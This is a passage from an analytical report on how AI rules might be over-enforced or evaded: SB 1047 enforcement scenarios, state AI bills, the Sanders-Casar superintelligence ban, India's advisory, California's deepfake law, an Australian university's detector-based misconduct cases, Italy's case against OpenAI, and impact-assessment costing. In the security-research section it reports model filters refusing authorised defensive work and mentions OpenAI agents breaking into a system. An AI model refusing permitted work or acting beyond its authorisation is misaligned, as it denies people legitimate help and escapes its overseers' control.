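An early ruling would help more. Suppose the developer could ask a judge, for $2 million, whether the law covers this sort of accident at all. It wins 85% of the time and the case ends there. The rest of the time it goes on to a full trial, for $12 million in all, and loses:

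0.85 × $2 million + 0.15 × ($12 million + $20 million) = $6.5 million

A tester who finds a vague phrase should therefore also check how soon a defendant can get a judge to interpret it.

These sums leave out concessions other than money. A developer in a hurry to release its next model might accept years of extra audits that cost the enforcer nothing and that a court might never have ordered. Or it might refuse to settle a case it could win, because it expects to deal with the same official again.

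### An official who wants to stop AI

In Chilson's second scenario, which doesn't depend on an accident, the people running the state agency want to slow or stop the development of new models, and they look for anything in the bill that would help.

An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to certify before training that their model was safe, so a hostile agency could easily have claimed that training had to wait until it accepted the certificate. The later text only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety protocol. Chilson thought this word weakened the claim but didn't rule it out. An agency could still try to persuade the few companies involved to wait for its approval. The Attorney General could also investigate a protocol as soon as it arrived, demand more information and ask a court to halt development in the meantime.

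Officials could also have issued guidance that reasonable care rules out releasing open-source models, since a developer can't withdraw a model that anyone can download. They could have used the audit rules to restore deleted provisions. Chilson also warned that they could redefine which models the bill covered "without clear limits". That warning is overstated, because the bill itself set the $100 million minimum for training costs and the agency could change only the number of operations.

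The tester should note which of these moves an official can make alone. An official can issue guidance or request information without anyone's permission, but has to ask a judge for an injunction. One who mainly wants delay would probably rely on guidance and information requests.

### The supporters' replies and the veto

SB 1047's author, state senator Scott Wiener, and other supporters replied that reasonable care is among the most familiar standards in American law. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers already owe it, and people could already sue AI developers for negligence. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols. A careful company would have had a good answer to a prosecutor who treated the accident as proof.

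Supporters could also point out that the Attorney General would have needed a judge to impose a penalty or stop a model, and that members of the public could not have sued over breaches of the safety duties. Chilson answers that judges don't restrain an enforcer when the case settles. That objection is serious for many laws but weaker for this one, because a company that spends over $100 million training a single model can afford a trial.

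By the time Chilson published his reading, legislators had already removed several of the provisions that critics feared most:

- a new Frontier Model Division, although a board in another agency inherited many of its powers
- that division's power to set requirements that developers had to meet before releasing a model
- coverage of models with "similar performance" to the largest ones, which could have caught much smaller developers
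- possible criminal penalties
- fees on developers.

Chilson complains that supporters had repeatedly called concerns about these provisions fanciful. The amendments suggest that at least some of the concerns were reasonable, though critics' worst-case readings weren't the only pressure for changes. Anthropic, whose models the bill could have covered, had also asked for several in July 2024.

The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope rather than to how prosecutors might enforce it. He argued that the bill covered too little, because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it covered too much, because it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, the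 next year.

SB 1047 was vetoed, so Chilson's predictions were never tested. He had expected the bill to delay the release of the largest models by three to six months, but gave no calculation for that estimate.

### Over-compliance without a prosecutor

A law can stop harmless conduct even if no official enforces it. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) describes how this could happen to people who test computer systems for flaws with the owners' permission. The project, which promotes policies that protect such researchers, read the bills in August 2026. Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

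None of the ten makes a researcher liable for anything. They regulate large AI developers, whose models many researchers now use, and most of them could affect researchers through a chain of decisions:

1. The law lists cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that a developer must address.
2. The developer has to publish a written safety framework, so the framework names its models' hacking abilities as a risk to track.
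3. Having named the risk, the developer has to reduce it.
4. It can't easily tell a criminal's request from a researcher's, so it uses a blunt filter that blocks both.

These laws can lead a developer to restrict authorised testing even though they concern disasters. Depending on the bill, they require more than 50 or more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes anywhere near that. But a developer has to act before it knows how much damage a request will lead to, so it restricts the ability that could cause a disaster. In draft guidance in 2025, the US standards institute NIST warned that security research and misuse "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. It suggested, among other things, giving verified organisations access to the riskier abilities first, which would make independent researchers wait.

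disclose.io is careful about how much of this it can prove. It takes most of the chain from the statutes and NIST's guidance, but labels as inference the claim that state laws will make filters stricter than they already are. No statute orders a filter, and AI companies were refusing hacking requests before anyone drafted these bills. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use commercial models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The providers' filters blocked their first attempts, and they had to run an open model on their own computers. This is good evidence that filters can get in the way of defenders, but most of the state measures did not yet exist.

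Researchers could test the inference by sending the same authorised requests to several models before and after January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. But developers might also change their filters during that time for other reasons.

### Connecticut's definition

The cyberattack clauses are worded differently, and mock cases show the effect of these differences. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". California's law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Connecticut uses California's formulation but also defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". The table does not consider the damage thresholds.

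| Mock case | Michigan bill | California law | Connecticut law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hired tester directs a model to probe a client's network. | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A scanning agent probes a client's network overnight, with permission but nobody watching. | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| A criminal directs a model to break into a hospital's network. | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
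| An agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own. | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The entries include the word "arguably" because most people would not call an authorised test an attack. A judge might well agree with them, but a cautious compliance lawyer would prefer Connecticut's explicit wording.

disclose.io recommends that other states copy Connecticut's authorisation test. The third case, however, reveals a loophole in the formula that Connecticut and California share, since a criminal who supervises the model closely falls outside it. Michigan's drafters could avoid both faults by keeping their wider wording about assistance and adding the authorisation test. They should be careful about copying the rest of Connecticut's definition, which requires the intruder to impair the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. Someone who only copied patients' records might not meet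 it, although the law separately mentions theft.

Connecticut's definition also doesn't stop a developer from refusing to help an authorised tester. Preventing such refusals would require a safe harbour, a provision stating that specified conduct does not breach the rule. None of the ten bills has one for this research.

Testers should give little weight to promises of restraint that are not in the law. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline hacking cases against good-faith security researchers, but the same policy states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

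### Would the Sanders-Casar bill ban today's models?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has started a similar argument about overreach. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Two months after it was introduced, Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it would also outlaw models people already use.

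Schlangen's argument depends on the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. An enforcer could cite the press release as evidence that today's models fall under the ban.

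The developer could reply that the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, and that a model that does many of a researcher's tasks has not necessarily automated the whole process. But it would still have to deal with the words "greatly accelerate". METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Many judges would probably consider doubling the pace a great acceleration.

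Other traits on the list could cover much simpler software. One is the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and a poker program deceives them whenever it bluffs. A court could exempt the poker program because the bill describes precursor traits as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. The same wording would not exempt a model that speeds up AI research, since that is the most direct route to superintelligence.

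Before Schlangen wrote, Roll Call had reported in September that Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would not pause all AI systems and hoped AI would bring medical breakthroughs. A spam filter would surely escape the pause, but Schlangen objects to the separate ban on precursor traits, which applies to possessing a system as well as developing one. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the new agency the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests they expected developers to alter some systems and keep them.

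Schlangen is therefore probably right about the most advanced models on sale in late 2026, though the phrase "today's AI" in his headline is too broad. This matters because of the penalties. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that had read the sponsors' press release would find it hard to claim it didn't know its model might be covered.

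Whether this is a drafting fault depends on what the sponsors want. If they want developers to withdraw or cut back the most advanced existing models, the text does what they intended, and their critics disagree with the policy rather than the drafting. If they want to stop only future systems, the list covers too much.

Their public descriptions do not settle this. Sanders and Casar first defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti described a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. In a clip published as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar spoke of AI too powerful for humans "to control it or turn it off". A model that equals human experts at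 most tasks and shuts down when told to would meet the first definition but not Casar's description in the clip.

Reason reports that in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once without defining it. If the new bill's drafters borrow the first precursor trait instead, they will have to decide whether it covers a coding assistant that AI researchers use every day.

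## AI rules that were enforced or obeyed beyond their purpose

No prosecutor ever used SB 1047, and the Sanders-Casar bill is not law, so arguments that either one overreaches are predictions. There is evidence of how four other rules were enforced or obeyed: an Indian government advisory, a California law on election deepfakes, an Australian university's misconduct rules, and the European privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT.

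A complaint about overreach may really be a complaint about the policy itself, as with the Sanders-Casar bill. A rule is misapplied if it is applied to conduct outside its makers' stated purpose, or if the enforcer exceeds its powers or ignores its own procedures. The first three cases meet this test at least in part. The Italian case meets it only on the question of who had the power to act.

### India's permission for "unreliable" models

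On 1 March 2024, weeks before a national election, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory. It allowed them to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's "explicit permission", as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label the models as fallible. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) traces the advisory to an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

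Every language model makes mistakes, so an official applying India's AI advisory could have called any of them unreliable. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, soon explained that he meant large platforms and not start-ups, but the advisory addressed all platforms. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

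The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. This is partly fair, since few governments withdraw a policy within two weeks.

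The harm is hard to show, because a start-up that put off a launch during those two weeks had no reason to announce it. But a single mock case would have exposed the fault. Suppose a small company has a chatbot for farmers that sometimes gets planting dates wrong. The advisory would not have helped testers decide whether the chatbot was "unreliable", which official should approve it or how long that official could take. Chandrasekhar's explanation also shows that the ministry had a narrower rule in mind and could have written it down.

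### California's election deepfakes and the Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advert for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was parody. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an advert "should be illegal".

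California's legislature was already considering AB 2839. The bill banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive content" about a candidate in the 120 days before an election if the content was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". Content was materially deceptive if someone had digitally created or altered it so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. Newsom signed the bill on 17 September 2024, and it took effect immediately. Kohls sued the same day.

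California had a serious reason for the law. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) cites this call and research suggesting that deepfakes can keep people from voting. The brief also argues that the law "does not generally prohibit parody or satire", because it covers only content that purports to be authentic.

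That stated purpose makes this a case of over-inclusion, although Newsom's post suggests that at least one of the law's backers wanted it to cover the Harris video. Satirists often imitate their targets closely. Judge John Mendez found in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, so the law covered them. This finding also supports the state's worry, since a joke that fools voters can mislead them as well as a lie can. At the hearing, however, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal, so a satirist could hardly have been expected to know.

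Mendez found several other faults:

- Anyone who received the content could sue, even if it had done them no harm, which invited malicious lawsuits.
- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one. A fabricated video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child would have been legal.
- Nobody could say reliably what would harm a candidate. A fake clip in which a candidate calls for open borders might please some voters and repel others.
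- Satire was lawful only with a label, and the label could fill the screen. A compulsory disclaimer, Mendez wrote, "would kill the joke".

He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but ruled that it could have protected them with narrower measures, such as a ban on lies about when and where to vote. The law breached the free-speech guarantees of both the US and California constitutions, and it was too vague.

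No official or voter had enforced AB 2839 against Kohls. The harm to him came from the threat of enforcement, which was short because Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after Newsom signed it. Associated Press (2024) quoted Mendez as saying that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". The final order of August 2025 protects only the three named plaintiffs, though it gave other satirists a strong precedent.

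### What the legislature's reviewers saw

AB 2839 still had an outright exemption for satire when two committees examined it, as shown in California Assembly's *AB 2839* (2024) from April and California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839* (2024) for a hearing on 2 July. The Senate committee's staff thought a legal challenge was possible but considered the bill "arguably narrowly tailored". Legislators later replaced the exemption with the labelling duty. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) alleges that they coordinated this with Newsom's office, but the institute represents Kohls.

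The satire problem didn't exist yet when the reviewers did their work, so they can't be blamed for missing it. They would have found it by rerunning a parody case after the amendment. The free-speech group FIRE saw the problem when the bill passed, and compared the label requirement to making a comedian announce every joke.

Other faults were already in the July text. The staff described the right of any recipient to sue but didn't mention how someone might abuse it. They also saw a safeguard in the requirement that plaintiffs prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence". But a high standard of proof does little to limit a wide definition. Kohls had openly used AI to make Harris say things she never said, so a plaintiff could easily have proved that part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected at the hearing, mainly on behalf of people who republish other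 people's content.

### The 2026 repair

California amended the law with AB 502 on 19 September 2026, in time for the November election. The bill changes most of the provisions that Mendez criticised (GovBuddy, *AB 502*, 2026).

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Satire** | Allowed only with a label | Allowed with a label, or if a reasonable person would understand it as satire |
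| **Test for content about candidates** | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects | Material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election |
| **Who can sue** | Any recipient, candidates and committees in the election, elections officials | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the election, elections officials |
| **Period before an election** | 120 days | 30 days |
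| **Label on a video** | At least as large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the picture's height or width, whichever is less |

The new label takes up much less of the screen. Suppose a video is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and its title is in letters 200 pixels high. The satire label has about 65 characters. If each character is roughly half as wide as it is high, the old law required a label about 6,500 pixels long at the title's size, or four lines that cover most of the screen for the whole video. The new minimum letter height is about 43 pixels, so the label fits on one line.

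According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025), legislators were responding to Mendez's 2024 injunction. They kept the 120-day period in that version and shortened it later. The exemption for recognisable satire would probably protect the Harris video, because few people would believe that a candidate had called herself a diversity hire. A deadpan clip about a slightly absurd tax plan would be less likely to qualify. Any candidate in the election, including the target's opponents, could still sue. The law also still singles out speech by its topic, which was one of Mendez's main objections.

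The companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that he found it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The state has appealed. The ruling doesn't show that anyone applied AB 2655 beyond its purpose.

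### Accused by a detector

Australian Catholic University (ACU) bans students from using generative AI, paraphrasing tools or translation tools without permission. ACU misapplied this rule to students who had used no AI at all. A student who writes an essay in Vietnamese and translates it with software does break the rule as its makers intended, however unfair that may seem.

Australian Catholic University used a detector from the software company Turnitin that highlights suspicious passages and estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, the university's instructions to lecturers, sensibly warns of false positives and says the detector "should not be used as the sole evidence" for an allegation. Turnitin gave a similar warning on its website.

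*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that documents and emails obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC show Australian Catholic University (ACU) regularly relying on an AI detector alone. The detector's report attributed 84% of one paramedic student's essay to AI. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the report's highlighting. Officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories, so in practice the accused had to prove their innocence.

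Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for Australian Catholic University to clear her of academic misconduct. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this contributed to her missing out on one. Innocent students go through the same formal investigations as guilty ones, and the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of the emotional effects of these investigations at two Australian universities.

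The ABC's documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but gave no total. She said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, which is hard to reconcile with the paramedic student's account. Broadley also acknowledged that investigations had been too slow and said ACU no longer asks for search histories.

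How people read the detector's score may be part of the problem. ACU's guidance states that the tool identifies AI writing "with 98 per cent confidence", and a lecturer could take this to mean that a flagged student is 98% likely to have cheated. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 400 AI essays and 190 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

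The guidance suggests looking for other signs, including "absence of typographical errors". A student's careful proofreading could therefore count as the second piece of evidence against her.

ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of its problems. The university could have foreseen most of this, because it had written the key warning itself. An adversarial reviewer playing a lecturer with 200 essays to mark would have noticed that the guidance doesn't say who checks for additional evidence before the student gets an email, or what happens to the transcript in the meantime.

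ACU may not be unusual. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, describes a hearing at which a student was asked only why their writing might have been flagged as AI-generated, and was then told the technology was known to be unreliable. The university dropped the allegation a week later. The university says it doesn't treat the detector's result as definitive proof. UMSU's account is anonymous and comes from an organisation that represents students, so it is weaker evidence than ACU's internal documents.

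### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April in return for changes by OpenAI, and access was restored at the end of the month.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users. The Garante also accused it of failing to report the breach, check users' ages or carry out an earlier information campaign.

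The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge and annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the wrong country's regulator had imposed it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that handles data across borders deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European base. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case.

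The GDPR doesn't specify what happens when a company acquires a base during an investigation. In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, advised that the case should move to the new lead authority unless an authority had already made a final decision. But the Board added that the question arose "mainly" with continuing violations. The Garante took this as permission to keep jurisdiction over the violations it considered finished, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland.

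The judge rejected that reading, partly because "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to study the violations in detail before deciding which authority had jurisdiction. Other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The Court of Rome considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the judgment as overturning "the substance" of the Garante's decision. Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's training was lawful, and the judgment did not annul the 2023 ban. The Garante overreached by keeping a case that it should have handed over. Whether it also read the GDPR's privacy duties too widely is still open,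 and people who thought the ban excessive were disputing a policy.

A mock case about a company that opens an Irish office halfway through an investigation would have exposed the gap in the GDPR. The French and Swedish authorities in effect ran that test when they asked the board for its opinion. But the board's answer gives a company under investigation by a strict authority a reason to establish its main base in another member state before that authority decides.

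### Four causes

In India and California, most of the harm came from wording that was broader than the officials' purpose. A tester could have shown them the difference with two or three mock cases. At ACU, the crucial instruction was narrow and clear, but staff apparently ignored it. Better drafting would have helped there only if it had also stopped a referral that lacked the extra evidence.

Unreliable evidence was decisive only at ACU. It is especially dangerous in AI rules because the enforcer may be unable to observe whether anyone used AI, and so has to rely on a software estimate. A reviewer should ask what evidence an innocent person could offer in their defence. Kohls could point to his parody label, but a student who typed an essay straight into a laptop may have no drafts to show.

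All the targets outside India eventually had their cases heard, but some waited much longer than others. Kohls had lawyers ready to file within minutes of the signing and won an injunction in fifteen days. OpenAI waited sixteen months for its judgment, although the court suspended the fine within five months, once the company agreed to guarantee the full amount. Madeleine had no such protection, and her record stayed incomplete for six months, a serious delay for a job applicant because an appeal that comes after the hiring season is of little use.

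The penalties also tended to be one-sided, with little risk for those who enforced a rule wrongly. A lecturer who misses a cheat may face criticism, while one who accuses an honest student loses little beyond time. The California law makes a defendant who loses an injunction case pay the other side's legal fees, but does not make a losing plaintiff do the same. AB 502 kept this imbalance, although California's separate law against lawsuits that suppress speech may let some defendants recover their costs. In Rome each side bore its own costs, so the Garante lost the fine but paid no penalty for having kept the case.

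These four cases are a poor guide to how often overreach happens. Each became public because a target could afford to sue, a journalist obtained documents, or a ministry openly reversed itself. If a comedian quietly deletes a video, the public doesn't find out. Rules that work as intended also attract little attention, so counting scandals can't show whether overreach is common or rare.

Even ACU's figures don't show how many students were wrongly accused. If the ABC's total is right, about 1,500 referrals, a quarter of the total, were dismissed, but some of those students may have cheated without leaving enough evidence. Other students who had done nothing wrong may have accepted a penalty to avoid months of waiting, and the university would have counted them as confirmed breaches.

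## Counting evasion and over-compliance in an impact assessment

Officials choosing between drafts need an estimate of how many firms will escape a rule and how many will spend money on it needlessly. This estimate belongs in the impact assessment, which sets out a proposed rule's likely costs, benefits and alternatives. The main assessments of AI rules in Europe and California left evasion and needless spending out of their totals.

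### How an assessment works

The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act followed the usual steps:

1. Officials describe the problem. The Commission argued that AI systems can be so opaque and changeable that authorities struggle to prove a breach of existing law.
2. They compare options with a baseline, meaning what would happen without a new rule. The Commission's options ran from a voluntary label to duties for every AI system. It chose duties for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes for the rest.
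3. They estimate the costs to firms and public authorities.
4. They estimate the benefits, in money where they can.
5. An independent body reviews the draft. In Brussels this is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which can send an assessment back.

Official guidance on impact assessment covers compliance but does not always require a numerical estimate of it. The OECD's 1995 checklist for regulators includes the question "How will compliance be achieved?" Under the EU's toolbox, assessors should consider compliance and enforcement, but the standard cost model, the usual EU method for costing paperwork, assumes that firms meet every requirement. In the United States, under the White House budget office's Circular A-4, agencies describing the baseline should consider how far firms obey existing rules. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines normally assume full compliance with a new rule,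 though analysts can test other rates. The guidelines also discuss over-compliance, but mainly by regulated firms that cut pollution more than required, not by firms outside the rule.

Assuming full compliance prevents an agency from understating a rule's costs by supposing that firms will ignore it. But it also leads the agency to count benefits from firms that will evade the rule.

### A rule for 1,000 firms

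Suppose a rule covers 1,000 firms. Each firm that complies produces €50,000 of public benefit and spends €20,000, so full compliance yields a net benefit of €30 million. Now suppose 400 firms restructure to escape the rule, at €5,000 each, and 500 firms outside the rule spend €8,000 each to be safe, with no added benefit.

| | Firms | Net value per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 600 | €30,000 | €18 million |
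| Escape | 400 | −€5,000 | −€2 million |
| Outside the rule, but spend to be safe | 500 | −€8,000 | −€4 million |
| **Net value** | | | **€12 million** |

The rule is still worth having, but it has lost 60% of its value. Each escape costs €35,000, because the public loses €30,000 of net benefit and the firm spends €5,000 on restructuring. If over-compliance stays at €4 million, the net value reaches zero when

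€30 million − €4 million − (€35,000 × escaping firms) = 0

which gives about 743 firms, or 74% of those covered. Without over-compliance it would take 86%.

The next table shows how much each assumption matters, starting from the €12 million result and changing one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Effect of a 10% change | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per complying firm | €50,000 | €3 million | €30,000 |
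| Number of firms that escape | 400 | €1.4 million | 743 |
| Cost of complying | €20,000 | €1.2 million | €40,000 |
| Spending per outside firm | €8,000 | €0.4 million | €32,000 |
| Cost of escaping | €5,000 | €0.2 million | €35,000 |

A given percentage error changes the result most when it is in the benefit per firm. But officials' estimate of how many firms escape the rule could be much less accurate, as in New York, where the evidence fits any compliance rate from 5% to 100%. The rule is worth €22.5 million if 100 firms escape, but loses €2 million if 800 do.

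It also matters which firms escape. Suppose the 400 that escape are the more dangerous ones, and compliance would have produced €80,000 of benefit at each of them but only €30,000 at each of the other 600. The average is still €50,000. But the 600 firms that comply then produce only €6 million after costs, which equals the €6 million that other firms spend on escaping and over-complying. The rule's net benefit is therefore zero, although the escape rate is still 40%.

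An adversarial review can supply some of these inputs. Testers can count the firms able to use each loophole and estimate what using it would cost them. Mock cases on which a panel disagrees also suggest which firms outside the rule might comply just to be safe.

### What the AI Act would cost

The European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk system. It started from five figures in its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside consultants had prepared.

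| Requirement | Cost per system | Part of the €6,000–7,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because competent developers already do this |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |

The first three costs add up to about €10,800. The Commission rounded this down and subtracted a third for work that companies would do anyway. All five add up to €29,277, which is 17% of the €170,000 that the Commission assumed an average system costs to develop. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* gives the same percentage. The Commission's estimate was 4% to 5%.

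To get the total, the Commission applied its percentage to a high forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, which gave about €3 billion. It then assumed that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which cut the total to between €100 million and €500 million. It offered little evidence for that share beyond arguing that such uses would be exceptional, and it acknowledged that legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quoted the supporting study's warning that the true proportion was unknown. With appliedAI's later range of 18% to 58%, the same calculation gives roughly €540 million to €1.7 billion, though appliedAI's systems were not a random sample.

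The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft in December 2020 because it wanted a firmer basis for the list of high-risk systems and a clearer account of what they would cost. Its second opinion, in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), was positive, but the board still complained that the report didn't justify its cost levels or give their sources. A table attached to the opinion lists every benefit as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable", so nobody could have calculated the Act's net value, whether or not they accounted for avoidance.

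The European Commission noted one kind of avoidance, that developers might move their investment to uses outside the Act, but did not quantify it. On over-compliance, it assumed, contrary to the worked example, that smaller firms outside the high-risk category "could be sure that their applications are not considered high-risk" and would pay nothing. appliedAI later found many systems that it could not classify, so that confidence looks misplaced. The Commission's closest estimate of the cost of over-compliance was that voluntary codes could bring the total to €3 billion if every developer followed them in full. It treated this as spending that firms would choose because it earned them trust.

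The board asked whether developers might build high-risk systems outside Europe. Neither of its opinions mentions companies that redesign or relabel a product to escape the definition.

### Where the €400,000 came from

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF (2021), estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

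CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had co-written the supporting study, replied that the Center had misused its numbers. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000, but only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

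The Commission had left this cost out. Its staff argued that most companies making AI already had quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission departed from its own study by dropping whole categories of cost, and that the Center had apparently missed this.

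Whether firms already have a quality system affects how much avoidance to expect. Yew and colleagues used the €400,000 figure to show why a firm might look for a loophole. A start-up with no quality system has that incentive, but a medical-device maker that has run one for years may face a bill closer to €7,000, which would barely cover the legal fees for avoiding it.

### California's estimate and its revisions

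California's privacy regulator needed an assessment of a package of rules on automated decisions, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the first-year cost at $3.5 billion, including $835 million for the rules on automated decisions. They assumed each firm would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or about $22,000 to $33,000. Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 firms under the state's privacy law used automated decision technology, so the assessment averages the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of them.

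Those percentages are shares of firms that the rules might cover, not compliance rates. Behnke and colleagues had no scenario in which covered firms evaded the rules or uncovered firms spent money on compliance to be safe. They also excluded businesses with no physical presence in California, so the costs would have left out an online shop in Nevada that stopped selling to Californians.

Genest and Williams (2024) criticised that omission in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, which had an interest in high cost estimates. They also found an error in the estimated benefits. Behnke and colleagues had forecast losses from cybercrime by taking a simple average of past annual growth rates and compounding it. Losses from one type of email fraud had grown about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023, which is 24% a year compounded, but the assessment used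 45%. Over the 13 years to 2036, losses would grow 17-fold at the first rate and 123-fold at the second. With the correct rates, the forecast for all the cybercrimes in 2036 fell from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion, and the benefits of preventing them shrank accordingly.

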